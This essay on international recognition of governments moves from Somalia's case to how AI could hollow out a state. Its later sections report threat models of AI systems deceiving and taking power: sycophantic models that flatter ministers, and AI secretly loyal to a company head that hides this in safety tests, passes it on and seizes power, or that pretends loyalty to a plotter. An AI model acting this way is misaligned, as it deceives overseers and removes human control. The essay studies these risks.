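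In 2017 the Court held that the memorandum was a binding treaty. The minister had a document from the prime minister authorizing him to sign, and the memorandum's own terms said it took effect on signature. A state can invoke its own rules on who may sign to escape a treaty only if the breach of those rules would have been obvious to the other side. The Court saw no reason why Kenya should have known of a problem. It relied on documents and signatures, and did not consider how much of Somalia the government had controlled.

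This is a strong precedent for the power of a recognized title. A minister in a government that controlled a few districts bound the whole country, including a later government that wanted to disown the promise. The argument for the rule is that foreign governments cannot investigate the internal politics of every country they deal with. But the rule protects Kenya better than it protects Somalis, who had no practical way to stop the minister from signing and whose parliament objected too late.

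The memorandum did Somalia little harm. The Court read it as a promise about the commission's procedure that did not prescribe how to settle the border. It therefore heard the case, and in 2021 it drew a line much closer to Somalia's claim than to Kenya's. But the Heritage Institute (2026) reports that Kenya still asserts its maritime claims despite the judgment, and that Somalia has to defend its victory through constant diplomacy.

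### Aid, loans and natural resources

A recognized government can receive aid meant for the state, borrow in its name and sell its resources. For Somalia's present government, aid matters most. Bryden (2025) writes in *Somalia at Risk of Becoming a Jihadist State* that international recognition in 2012 gave the federal government unprecedented access to donors. Donors now spend $5 billion to $7 billion a year on Somalia. About $1 billion of that goes directly to the government and makes up roughly 70 percent of its 2025–26 budget. Bryden thinks the government would struggle to run even Mogadishu without that money.

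The right to borrow was much less useful, because Somalia still owed debts from Barre's rule. When the International Monetary Fund (IMF) recognized the federal government in April 2013, the government became responsible for about $350 million in overdue payments to the Fund, which could not lend to it until they were cleared. Somalia cleared them only in March 2020, after years of financial reforms, and the Fund then approved a new three-year loan arrangement of about $395 million. Creditors completed a $4.5 billion debt relief program in December 2023.

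A recognized title also does not guarantee access to money the state already owns abroad, as the Somali rice case of 1992 and the disputes over Libyan and Venezuelan assets showed.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that the rights to borrow and to sell resources do serious harm. Pogge compares a dictator with a gang that overpowers the guards of a warehouse. The gang can hand the goods to a buyer, but the buyer does not become their legal owner. If the gang overpowers a government instead, other countries treat the gang as entitled to sell the nation's oil, and the buyer becomes the oil's legal owner. The new rulers can also borrow, and the country must repay the loans even after it has removed those rulers.

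Pogge concludes that the money helps bad rulers stay in power, because they can buy weapons and supporters with it, and that the prospect of the money encourages people to seize power. His main example is Nigeria, a large oil exporter that the military ruled for most of the years from 1966 to 1999.

One reply to Pogge is that Norway and Botswana have the same rights and have used them well, so the rights alone cannot explain bad government. Pogge can accept this, because he claims only that the rights make coups more attractive where institutions are weak, and both countries had fairly solid institutions before they became rich from oil or diamonds.

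A harder reply is that if other countries withdrew the rights, people living under a dictator would still need imports, and somebody would have to be able to pay for them. Sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s contributed to severe hardship without removing Saddam Hussein. Someone would also have to decide which governments lose the rights, and the UN has struggled even to decide who represents Myanmar. Pogge suggests that a new democracy could announce that it will not repay the debts of anyone who later overthrows it. This avoids part of the problem, since the country would be making the rule for itself and lenders would know about it beforehand.

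Somalia complicates Pogge's account, in which a group takes control and then receives the title. The government in Mogadishu received the title first, and the money that came with it funded much of the limited control the government has.

A recognized title is less useful for resources on land, because the seller has to be able to deliver them. A recognized government can license fishing boats from an office, as Somalia did in December 2018 for 31 Chinese tuna vessels. Ports are harder to license this way because regional administrations run Berbera, Bosaso and Kismayo. Bryden estimates that each of Somalia's four port economies brings in $100 million to $400 million a year. *General description of the security situation in Somalia*, published by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), notes that the federal government has ended all its agreements with the United Arab Emirates, including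 those on ports. The government could cancel the contracts, but it does not administer the ports outside Mogadishu.

Armed groups without a recognized title can sell resources too. In 2006, UN monitors recommended that the Security Council ban charcoal exports and fishing fees from foreign vessels, because both were financing weapons. Clapham (1996) argues in *The privatisation of diplomacy* that African insurgents were gaining access to the international system on terms close to those of recognized governments. For example, Charles Taylor's rebels exported timber and iron ore from the parts of Liberia they held in the early 1990s.

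But those terms were never quite equal. Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026) reports that the Security Council has again authorized the interception of ships at sea to enforce its ban on charcoal exports. Al-Shabaab can find buyers for charcoal, but a foreign navy may lawfully seize the cargo.

### Giving orders at home

Recognition from abroad also affects who can give orders inside a country. Englebert (2009), in *Africa*, calls this power legal command. Only officials of a recognized state can issue decrees, permits, land titles and appointments that count as law there. Englebert argues that this power survives even when the state runs out of money and can no longer provide any services, because it comes from recognition.

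A bankrupt government can therefore still reward people by giving them offices. An unpaid governor, customs officer or court clerk can charge people for a stamp. Even the victims of such officials may come to depend on the system, for instance by earning a living as go-betweens. Englebert argues that secession is rare in Africa because people who left a recognized state would lose these rewards.

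The Congolese Rally for Democracy, a rebel group, behaved much as this theory predicts. From 1998 it held a large part of the eastern Congo with Rwandan support. It appointed governors, collected taxes and in 2000 gave one company a monopoly on exports of coltan, an ore used in electronics. It did not declare independence. Its leader became one of the Congo's four vice presidents under a peace deal in 2003. Rwanda's wishes and the African rule against secession could also explain why the rebels did not declare independence, but they clearly valued the offices of the state they were fighting.

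Englebert calls Somalia a partial exception to the pattern of survival. Somaliland's decision to leave in 1991 fits the theory, since there was no longer a central government with offices to share. Puntland, a region in the northeast, fits less well because it set up its own administration in 1998 but stayed formally part of Somalia, even though the country still had no government.

Legal command also fails if a rival runs courts that people obey. Ibrahim and Majid (2024), in *Questions of Sovereignty*, describe how al-Shabaab taxes businesses even in areas the government holds. Many Somalis take disputes to al-Shabaab's courts because they consider the courts relatively fair and know that the group will enforce the judgments. A land title from Mogadishu is worth little to someone whose neighbor has won the land in an al-Shabaab court. So Englebert seems right that legal command can survive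 a bankrupt central government, but it still needs local officials who have not been driven out.

### Voting at the United Nations

In June 2024 the General Assembly elected Somalia to the Security Council for 2025 and 2026. Its ambassador presided over the Council in January 2026, the first time Somalia had held the presidency since January 1972. Somalia's foreign minister during that earlier term was Omer Arteh Qalib, who was writing letters from a Riyadh hotel two decades later.

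Somalia's seat on the UN Security Council gives it one of 15 votes on binding decisions about war and sanctions, regardless of how much territory its government controls. In November 2025, Bryden estimated that the government controlled Mogadishu and a few nearby towns, while al-Shabaab controlled about 30 percent of the country. In March 2026, according to EUAA, the federal army retook the southwestern city of Baidoa from a regional leader who had broken with the president. But in the year ending March 31, 2026, al-Shabaab regained several strategic towns in central Somalia, and the leaders of Puntland and Jubaland continued to reject the president's government.

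In October 2026 the Somali government's national security adviser said it had retaken more than 55 percent of the territory that militants used to hold, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Claims 55 Percent of Al-Shabaab Territory Liberated* (2026). The figure depends on the starting date and is hard to reconcile with the previous year's losses. Al-Shabaab still controlled large parts of central Somalia, according to an AFP report at the end of that month in New Vision's *UN ends its Somalia political mission after three decades* (2026). In late November, foreign troops began to withdraw, according to Garowe Online's *As foreign troops withdraw from Somalia, could al-Shabab take over?* (2026).

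The government's legal position at home is also in doubt. On November 5, Somalia's Supreme Court ruled that the president's term had expired on May 15 and parliament's on April 14, and it ordered elections within 90 days, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Supreme Court Rules Extension of President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud's Term Unlawful* (2026). The former president who brought the case, Sharif Sheikh Ahmed, had led the transitional government when its minister signed the memorandum with Kenya. On November 30, the Security Council voted unanimously to renew the work of the experts who monitor sanctions on al-Shabaab. Somalia's government cast one of the 15 votes despite the court's ruling, and although it had probably lost more of the country to al-Shabaab than it held.

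A vote does not bring much influence. The Heritage Institute found that Somalia's mission in New York has only a few permanent staff and cannot attend all the informal talks where other members draft resolutions. The mission often has to decide how to act without instructions from Mogadishu. The institute also thinks that dependence on donors, especially the United States, affects how Somalia votes on matters that are not vital to it. This is plausible, but the institute interviewed only three people and acknowledges that no official documents describe this influence.

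Ibrahim and Majid suspect that honors like the Council seat reduce the government's incentive to win support at home. Somali diplomats could answer that the seat gives them one of the few places where they can defend the country's borders, which mattered a lot after Israel recognized Somaliland.

### How much control each power needs

These governments were short of territory. A government whose decisions AI systems in effect made might have an army, tax offices and courts that worked perfectly well, so it could probably use even the powers that demand the most control. From least demanding to most, they are:

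1. **Voting.** This needs no territory, only a delegate whom the other members accept.
2. **Inviting foreign forces.** An exile can do this, but only with broad international support and a country willing to send troops.
3. **Signing treaties.** A minister with the right papers can bind a state from a hotel room. Keeping the promise may take real control, depending on what it is. Not objecting to Kenya's claim took none, whereas policing a coast takes a navy.
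4. **Receiving aid and loans.** Donors and lenders generally want a finance ministry that can account for the money. A government that holds little more than the capital can manage this, though Somalia's waited almost seven years after the IMF recognized it for a new IMF loan.
5. **Giving orders at home.** A permit is useful only where local officials honor it, so this power shrinks with every district a rival takes over.
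6. **Selling resources on land.** The seller needs the mine, the road and the port. Fishing and offshore oil rights are much easier to sell, and belong nearer to treaties on this list.

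## How AI could take over a government's decisions while its offices remain

In 2006 Somalia's ministers could make their own decisions, but few people outside Baidoa had to obey them. In a government hollowed out by AI, ministers would still hold their posts and people would obey the government's orders, but AI would in effect make the decisions.

A government could keep its offices but lose control of its decisions through AI, either gradually or suddenly. Officials who delegate a decision to an AI system can still check the result and take the decision back, so delegation on its own is ordinary administration, much like leaving passport applications to a passport office. Delegation becomes dependence when officials keep the legal right to take decisions back but no longer have the knowledge, staff or time to do so. A government could lose control this way without anyone intending it. In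 a seizure, a person or small group deliberately uses AI to take power that the law does not give them. The government could lose control then too, but humans would be making the decisions.

### From advice to administration

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever plans to take power. For a government, the process they describe would go roughly like this:

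1. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass.
2. They also have AI systems draft the laws and explain what existing law means.
3. AI systems replace many of the officials who carry out the law, including in the courts and the police.
4. Government becomes so complex that people can review its decisions only with the help of more AI systems.
5. Citizens still vote and ministers still hold office, but neither group has much effect on the main decisions.

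Humans would then only "nominally maintain sovereignty". This could happen without anyone wanting it, because there are good reasons for each step toward it. AI systems can work around the clock and apply rules more consistently than people do. If their developers succeed in controlling them, they won't take bribes or build up a following of their own, as human officials sometimes do. A government that refuses to use AI may fall behind rival states that adopt it.

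Citizens would lose influence along with their ministers. Governments have historically had to take some account of their people because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-run state with "rentier states", which live on outside income such as oil revenue. A government that does not tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and the citizens tend to take less part in politics. It can also use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, its government could similarly live on taxes on AI profits.

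AI could make a government less dependent on people than oil does, because even a rich oil state needs human soldiers and police. They can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats them risks a coup. A government with automated security forces would not have to worry about either.

The comparison with oil states is good evidence that a government can neglect citizens it does not need, though Norway shows that this does not always happen. It is not evidence that ministers would lose control to AI systems, since the rulers of oil states are often firmly in charge. That claim depends on the fourth step, in which government becomes too complex for people to review. This step is plausible but more speculative, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that such a loss of influence would be hard to measure.

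### What reaches the ruler

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) describes how a ruler can lose control while keeping the throne. Niu distinguishes the formal right to decide from the practical capacity to govern, and argues that this capacity tends to move to whoever handles the ruler's information. Chinese emperors had the final say on everything, but could not see most of their empire or read most of the reports from it. Niu takes three mechanisms from their history and looks for each in modern AI systems.

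The first is to make honesty dangerous. In 207 BC, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would obey him. He presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some agreed with Zhao Gao, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. After that, officials were too frightened to contradict him, so the emperor could no longer rely on them for the truth.

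Niu's modern equivalent is a sycophantic language model. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the training can produce a model that tells users what they already believe. A minister who asks such a model about a favorite policy may get a confident case for it and hear little about its problems. As with Zhao Gao, the ruler doesn't hear the bad news, though the comparison is rather loose because Zhao Gao made officials agree with him, while a sycophantic model agrees with the ruler.

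Niu illustrates control over what the ruler sees with an example from the Tang dynasty. After the An Lushan rebellion of the 8th century, the emperors began sending military orders through palace eunuchs because they found the civil service too slow. These messengers gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could then influence his decisions without forging anything, since a famine report that reached him after he had approved a military campaign could not affect that decision.

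Many AI systems similarly search a large collection of documents and give the model that writes the answer only the few that seem most relevant. The user sees only the documents the search selected. Niu compares this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud and counted dual nationality as one sign of risk. Case officers could in theory review each file, but in practice the flag sent families into strict enforcement and debt collection that they found almost impossible to escape.

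In the Ming dynasty, secretaries gained control over the emperor's decisions by drafting them. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself. But the paperwork was too much for one person, so a body of secretaries called the Grand Secretariat began reading incoming reports and attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in red ink. He could write his own, but that meant working through the problem from the beginning, so the proposed reply usually became the decision.

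AI systems can now write the proposed replies. Niu's example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked right, and checking it meant looking up every case. The court punished the lawyer, who had signed the brief. The citations were eventually checked because the other side in a lawsuit has a reason to look for mistakes, but a draft that circulates inside a ministry may have no reader with such a reason.

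The Chinese cases show that these mechanisms are possible, but not how common they were, because Niu chose cases that each illustrate a mechanism clearly. The accounts also come from historians who wrote under later dynasties and may have had reasons to make an earlier court look badly run.

### A test in ten democracies

Niu also tried to test the idea with modern data. If digital administration hides failures from the ruler, it may also hide them from the public. Countries with more digital government should then have fewer publicly known AI failures, whether or not fewer occur.

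The test covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured public failures by recording whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of AI-related harms and controversies drawn mainly from news reports, contained any incident for each country and year. Niu measured digital government with the previous year's score on the UN's Online Service Index, which rates how extensive and sophisticated a country's online public services are. The analysis compared each country with itself in other years and allowed for a general trend over time.

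On the index, which runs from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a country had any recorded incident that year (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498, 80 observations). This result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

A second model, a logistic regression, could use only the six countries that had some years with incidents and some without, which gave 48 observations. The coefficient was −6.337, with a standard error of 3.190, which is significant at the 5 percent level. It implies that a rise of 0.1 in the index cuts the odds of a recorded incident nearly in half. Niu found no clear relationship between the index and the number of incidents per million people (−0.018, with a standard error of 0.124).

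Niu fairly calls this a "plausibility probe" rather than proof. Ten countries, let alone six, are very few for this kind of analysis. The UN publishes the index only every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain less information than they seem to. A government can also offer good online services, such as driving license renewal, without AI systems advising its cabinet. The database covers failures by private companies as well as governments, and it is not obvious why better public services would hide the companies' failures.

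Niu also discusses a simpler explanation, that capable governments may just have fewer failures or fix them before anyone is harmed. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out, because an administration that solves its problems and one that hides them would both leave a clean public record.

Niu answers that some highly digital governments had clean records while serious harm was building up. Besides the Dutch scandal, the main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts and left the people billed to prove them wrong. Poor people found the bills very hard to challenge, and the scheme continued until the harm was so widespread that it led to a Royal Commission. These cases show that a clean record can be misleading, but not how often, since we know only about the cases where the harm eventually came to light.

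### Seizure by a few people

The research organization Forethought is concerned about people deliberately using AI to take power. Its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as military strategy, weapons design, hacking and public administration. When the report appeared that April, many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

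Its starting point is that even dictators need other people. A general who wants to overthrow a government has to persuade soldiers to join, and a president who wants to rule alone needs officials who will carry out illegal orders. If AI systems that obeyed one person could do these jobs, that person would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers or officials.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch. The systems must prioritize the president's instructions and check only minimally whether they are legal. The press objects and some officials resign, but the president replaces those officials and other staff with AI systems. The courts, under pressure, let this go ahead. There may be no single moment when anyone could say that a coup has happened.

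Another scenario involves AI systems that are secretly loyal to the head of the company that makes them:

1. The head of the company replaces its human researchers with AI systems that obey only the company's head.
2. These systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next and conceals it during safety tests.
4. The government buys the systems and puts them to work in its offices and armed forces.
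5. The head of the company orders them to take over.

Forethought cites experiments in which researchers trained AI models to hide their goals until they had a chance to act on them. But it also said in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that somebody would probably notice because many people would have to work on it. Detection methods should also improve. The danger is greatest if one company gets so far ahead that nobody outside it can check its systems.

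A small group might be able to seize power even if the government didn't use AI. If only a few people had access to the best AI systems, they could use them to design new weapons or break into military computers. Forethought points out that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters stopped other forces from intervening.

In all of these scenarios a human ends up ruling. A president with an obedient AI army would have effective control of the country, perhaps more than any past dictator, so other governments deciding on recognition would face a familiar kind of case. The same is true of the head of an AI project who openly takes power, as the head of a US government project does in one of Forethought's examples. But someone with secretly loyal AI systems could also hollow out the government by leaving the ministers in office and telling them what to do, or by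 influencing the advice they receive.

Humans might not stay in power after a coup carried out with AI. Forethought notes that a plotter could rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves.

Niu fears that rulers will lose control to the systems that advise them, while Forethought fears that rulers will gain too much control over everyone else. Either could happen, depending on whether the systems do what the ruler wants and whether the ruler can tell. A president who replaces every human official with AI may also remove the last people who could warn that the systems no longer follow instructions.

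### Can ministers take the decisions back?

Ministers can cancel a contract, switch off a system or ignore its advice, and parliament can ban it, which is a serious objection to the idea that delegation leads to a loss of control. Australia, for example, eventually abandoned Robodebt.

Niu replies that officials can keep the right to say no while it keeps getting harder to use. An official who wants to check an AI system's draft properly has to redo the work that the system was supposed to save. Officials also have an incentive to defer to the system, because one who overrules it and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it and is wrong can say that it is usually reliable.

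Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop learning skills they expect AI to make worthless. Their argument is about the economy, but it also applies to a civil service. After 20 years of relying on AI to inspect taxes, a government that wanted human inspectors again might find that nobody had trained for the job.

China's history fits this reply quite well. The Hongwu Emperor did take back the power he had delegated by abolishing the office of chief minister, but the work still had to be done, and the secretaries who took it over acquired much of the same influence. So a ruler can get rid of a particular adviser and still depend on having one. Ending one program, such as Robodebt, is much easier than running a whole state without the systems it has come to rely on. On this view, a government can realistically revoke delegation while enough people still know how to do the job, but this becomes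 less realistic every year after that.

Niu proposes ways to keep the option open. An AI system could be required to list the documents it left out as well as those it used. Important decisions could wait until an official has looked at the evidence and written down a reason for approving them, and every recommendation could come with a case against it. An independent office could have the power to block a system that fails its checks. These measures seem sensible, but they all slow decisions down, and speed is a large part of why governments would use AI.

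Another objection is that there will be many AI systems, not one. A minister could put the same question to systems from three companies and compare the answers. Forethought similarly recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers. This would make secret loyalty much harder to exploit, since a developer would have to compromise its competitors' systems as well as its own. But Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise.

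Kulveit and colleagues doubt that checks and balances will be enough, although they are writing about the economy, culture and the state rather than rival AI products. They argue that all three face similar pressure to replace people, and that a remedy in one can weaken people's position in another. If AI puts most people out of work, state support would protect them from the market but make them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

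Competing AI advisers could have a similar weakness if they all learned to write what ministers like to read. Three drafts are still better than one, because the minister can check the points where they disagree. So competition probably preserves some choice, as long as the minister has time to read the drafts and somebody to discuss them with.

Government by AI might not differ much from how governments already work. Ministers sign papers they have not fully understood, on the advice of officials they cannot fully check. Civil servants draft France's laws, and people don't generally think France has lost its government as a result.

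Niu accepts that rulers have always depended on intermediaries, and thinks the important question is whether rulers can still verify and challenge what they are told. Kulveit et al. and Forethought emphasize instead that human officials are also citizens, who live under the laws they administer and can leak a document, resign or refuse an order. A government that replaces these officials with AI loses this protection, even if its constitution never mentioned it.

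These are good replies, but the objection still shows that relying on advice, even heavily, is not enough to make a government hollowed-out, because most existing governments would then qualify. A better sign would be that ministers who doubted the advice had no practical way to get a second opinion or act on it.

### Albania's virtual minister

The best-known attempt to give AI a formal place in government is in Albania. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced a "virtual minister" called Diella. Dawn (2025) reported that Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website and had helped to issue 36,600 digital documents. Rama said that it would now make all decisions on public tenders, the government contracts that companies bid for, and that this would make the tenders completely free of corruption.

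Legally, Diella never became a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree of September 15 did not list Diella as a cabinet member and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The article adds that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The Albanian Government lists Diella under the prime minister's responsibilities. Three days after the decree, the avatar argued in a speech shown on screens in parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as Semini reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025).

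There is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026. The actor who had lent Diella her face and voice was suing the government, saying she had agreed only to their use in the website assistant.

On November 17, 2026, the government presented a new system of centralized procurement in a video message from Diella, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Rama said the same day that a second avatar, Gjoni, would soon handle some procurement processes. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him looking forward to a time when the two would be much more in command of the process. This was more than a year after the original promise, and he still spoke of it as something to come.

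Even if Diella did award contracts, the people who choose its data and write its instructions would have much of the real power. Those people work for Albania's National Agency for Information Society. In December 2025, a court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior agency officials during an investigation into alleged corruption in public tenders. The agency was still under investigation for alleged bid-rigging when Diella's first year as "minister" ended, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

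A less famous Albanian plan is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault reports that the government intended to give each of 83 members of parliament an AI assistant by the end of 2026. The assistants would record the sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses during debates. Members could ignore the assistants, so this would only be the first step, but it would influence what politicians know and say in a way that Diella's speeches do not.

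The European Union, which Albania hopes to join, relies on human approval as a safeguard. According to DW, its AI Act requires a human decision-maker to review and sign off any algorithm that influences public administration. This keeps somebody responsible, but it would not necessarily prevent dependence on the algorithm. The Ming emperors depended on their secretaries even though they approved the secretaries' drafts.

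Albania is far from losing control of its government to AI. Diella has a title but no known power to decide anything, whereas AI in a hollowed-out government would make the decisions while humans kept their titles. The Dutch and Australian welfare systems came closer, because they made life-changing decisions that officials and citizens struggled to reverse. But each covered only one part of the state, and people outside the system eventually exposed what it had done.

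## Would other states keep recognizing a government controlled by AI

Other states would probably keep recognizing a government controlled by AI, at least until the AI's control harmed them. This is a prediction, because no country has reached this point and hardly anyone has written about what would happen if one did. Lawyers have discussed whether AI systems should be legal persons and who is responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets, but they have said much less about whether ministers who no longer decide anything are still a government.

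Mahmoudi and Moradinasab (2024), in *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and Failed States*, come closest to addressing this question. They compare AI with rebel groups, which can make a state fail by taking territory from its government, and they imagine AI holding territory much as the Taliban did in Afghanistan. The comparison fits the loss of control but little else. Rebels usually want to replace the ministers, whereas a government that has lost control to AI keeps its ministers in office. They also define a failed state as one that can no longer provide services such as security and health care, which an AI administration might provide very well.

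*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes sovereignty as an institution from sovereignty as a practice. The first is a status that only states can hold, and the second is the daily work of governing, which states often share with companies. This distinction is close to the one between title and control, but the paper uses it to study how governments deal with technology firms and does not address when a government might lose its status.

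Any answer has to rely on rules that states developed for coups, civil wars and occupations, and on guesses about how states would apply those rules to a government controlled by AI.

### A cabinet that can only sign

Calden is an invented country with a written constitution and honest elections. Over ten years, its ministries hand their drafting to an AI system that the state owns and runs on servers in the capital. The system writes the budget, the bills, the treaties and the lists of judges to appoint. Ministers sign these documents after reading summaries that the system also writes.

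One spring the cabinet rejects the budget and asks for a different one. The officials who could have written it retired years ago, and the software that pays pensions accepts instructions only from the system. Pensions stop for nine days. The ministers then sign the original budget, and they never refuse a draft again. People still pay their taxes, the courts still sit, and Calden's ambassadors stay at their posts.

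In the Somali rice case of 1992, the Queen's Bench Division considered whether a claimant was the constitutional government, how much administrative control it exercised by itself and how stable that control was, what dealings Britain had with it and, in marginal cases, how far other states recognized it.

Calden's cabinet is the constitutional government. It won an election, parliament supports it, and constitutions do not generally require ministers to write the documents they sign. Constitutional status counts for more now than it did in 1992. Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Identifying Governments in International Law*, finds that since the early 1990s states have preferred a constitutional claimant even to a rival who controls the country. When the Honduran president Manuel Zelaya was forced abroad in 2009, other states continued to treat him as president. After Adama Barrow won The Gambia's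 2016 election, they accepted him as president while the man he had defeated still held power. Barrow did not need control of the country to be accepted as its government, so Calden's cabinet can presumably remain the government without control.

The British ambassador also meets Calden's foreign minister as usual, and Mr Justice Hobhouse thought that when Britain has normal dealings with a regime as a government, the inference that it is the government would be almost impossible to rebut. Every other state recognizes the cabinet too, though a court would hardly need to consider this, because it matters only in marginal cases and this case is not marginal on paper.

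That leaves control. Calden certainly has a stable administration, but it is doubtful whether the cabinet runs it "of itself".

### What "of itself" could mean

Hobhouse took these words from the British statement of April 1980, and the date suggests that ministers had Cambodia in mind. A few months earlier, Britain had declined to recognize the government that Vietnam's army had installed there, although most states accepted the one that Tanzania's army had brought to power in Uganda. Pavlopoulos (2024), in *The Identity of Governments in International Law*, explains the difference with a statement from Australia, which thought the Cambodian government could not survive without foreign troops.

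Applying this to Calden means asking what would happen if the AI system disappeared. The cabinet would fail that test, as the nine days without pensions showed. But no government could run a country for long after its civil service, army and police had all resigned. So "of itself" has to mean without help from outside the state, rather than without any help.

A lawyer could call the system part of the state's administration, like the finance ministry, because Calden's government bought it, houses it and pays its electricity bill. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents could help states keep their treaties, similarly argues that when a state uses such agents, their acts should count as the state's own, and that making the agents legal persons would be unnecessary and perhaps harmful. But those agents generally follow their state's instructions. Calden's cabinet can't instruct its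 system, which makes it harder to call the system the cabinet's instrument.

Pavlopoulos defines effective control as "the effective direction of the exercise of public authority", which a state can achieve through whatever institutions it likes. Calden has excellent institutions, but its ministers don't direct them.

Even then, the ministers might keep their status. Pavlopoulos argues that neither an incumbent government nor a constitutional one needs effective control to remain the government. If so, a lack of control matters mainly for newcomers without a constitutional claim, such as Qalib's cabinet in Riyadh. Calden's ministers would then lose their status only if they failed a separate requirement of autonomy.

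A government lacks autonomy if it is subordinate to a foreign entity. Lawyers normally presume that a government is autonomous, and the jurist James Crawford wrote that anyone who disputes this usually faces "a formidable burden of proof". The challenger would have to show that foreign control systematically and permanently overrides the government's decisions on a wide range of matters.

The system's control over Calden is systematic, looks permanent and covers nearly everything. It also overrides the ministers' decisions, as they found out when they rejected the budget. The only element missing is foreign control.

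The ordinary meaning of "foreign" helps the cabinet, because an AI system on Calden's own servers is no more foreign than one of its own generals. The rule exists mainly to stop one state from running another through a front, and states have tolerated governments secretly or informally controlled by people within the country. In the 1980s, General Manuel Noriega ran Panama through a series of civilian presidents. Foreign governments knew this and still dealt with those presidents as heads of state.

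The rule's purpose supports the opposite conclusion. Pavlopoulos explains that the rule helps ensure that a government reflects the state's own choice. Calden's voters chose their ministers, but nobody chose to make the ministers obey the system. A court could extend the rule for that reason, but this would be a bold step because international law presumes that each state is free to arrange its government as it likes. Pavlopoulos also notes that the settled practice of a state's own institutions can form its constitution. After 20 years, someone could argue that signing whatever the system drafts has become part of Calden's constitution.

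The cabinet would be at greater risk of losing recognition if someone abroad controlled the system. If a foreign company hosted it and a foreign government could order the company to change it, Calden would start to look like an ordinary puppet state. *Algorithmic Foreign Influence* (Toma 2025) goes further and proposes a legal category for the political effects of foreign-built algorithms, including unintended ones. Its main example is TikTok, whose recommendations spread ethnic hate speech in Kenya before the 2022 elections.

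Toma is writing about public debate and proposes disclosure and audits, not derecognition. If states judged cabinets by the same idea, they would have to doubt almost every government that relies on a foreign model. Pavlopoulos also notes that foreign influence on a government's decisions does not by itself make the government subordinate. So who can change what a system does now seems to matter more than where it comes from.

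### Four versions of Calden

Suppose first that Calden's ministers had kept enough experienced staff to write a budget themselves. Other states would then have no reason to question their status, however rarely the ministers overruled the system. International law lets each state decide how to structure its administration, and delegating work to an AI system would be one way to do so. But nobody may know whether a delegation is revocable until someone tries to revoke it. Until the pensions stopped, Calden's ministers presumably thought they could revoke theirs.

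In the original example, the cabinet can't take the decisions back from the AI, but other states would probably keep recognizing the government, perhaps for decades. There is a respectable legal argument against recognizing the cabinet, but hardly anyone has a reason to make it. States already tolerate a good deal of dependence in the governments they recognize. For example, some countries restored relations with Venezuela in 2026 even though, by one journalist's account, its interim leader was doing what Washington wanted.

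Suppose the head of Calden's digital agency has secretly arranged for the system to obey only her. Forethought warns about this sort of loyalty to one person, particularly in armed forces. While the secret lasts, other states go on recognizing the cabinet because they don't know about the arrangement. If it were exposed, the cabinet's claim to recognition would probably become stronger. The official would be a domestic usurper and the ministers her victims, and states now tend to side with constitutional governments against usurpers. But if she worked for a foreign power, other states could call the cabinet a puppet, especially if the ministers stayed loyal to her after the exposure.

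In the hardest case, the ministers publicly admit that they have lost control. Calden's prime minister says on television that her cabinet has not made a real decision in two years, but she does not resign. This matters legally because, according to Pavlopoulos, people who hold a government's offices can keep their claim to be the government just by not resigning. The claim normally ends when the head of state or head of government resigns. A leader who says outright that he holds no office may also have given up the claim, as Muammar Gaddafi perhaps did in 2011 when he said that he had no post to resign from.

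A prime minister who says she has lost control is still prime minister. Exiled presidents often admit that they have lost control, usually while asking for help. President Eric Arturo Delvalle of Panama tried to dismiss Noriega in February 1988. The legislature removed Delvalle instead, but the United States continued to recognize him. Calden's prime minister could probably expect similar support from friendly governments, though they would stop trusting documents bearing her signature and ask her to confirm anything important in person.

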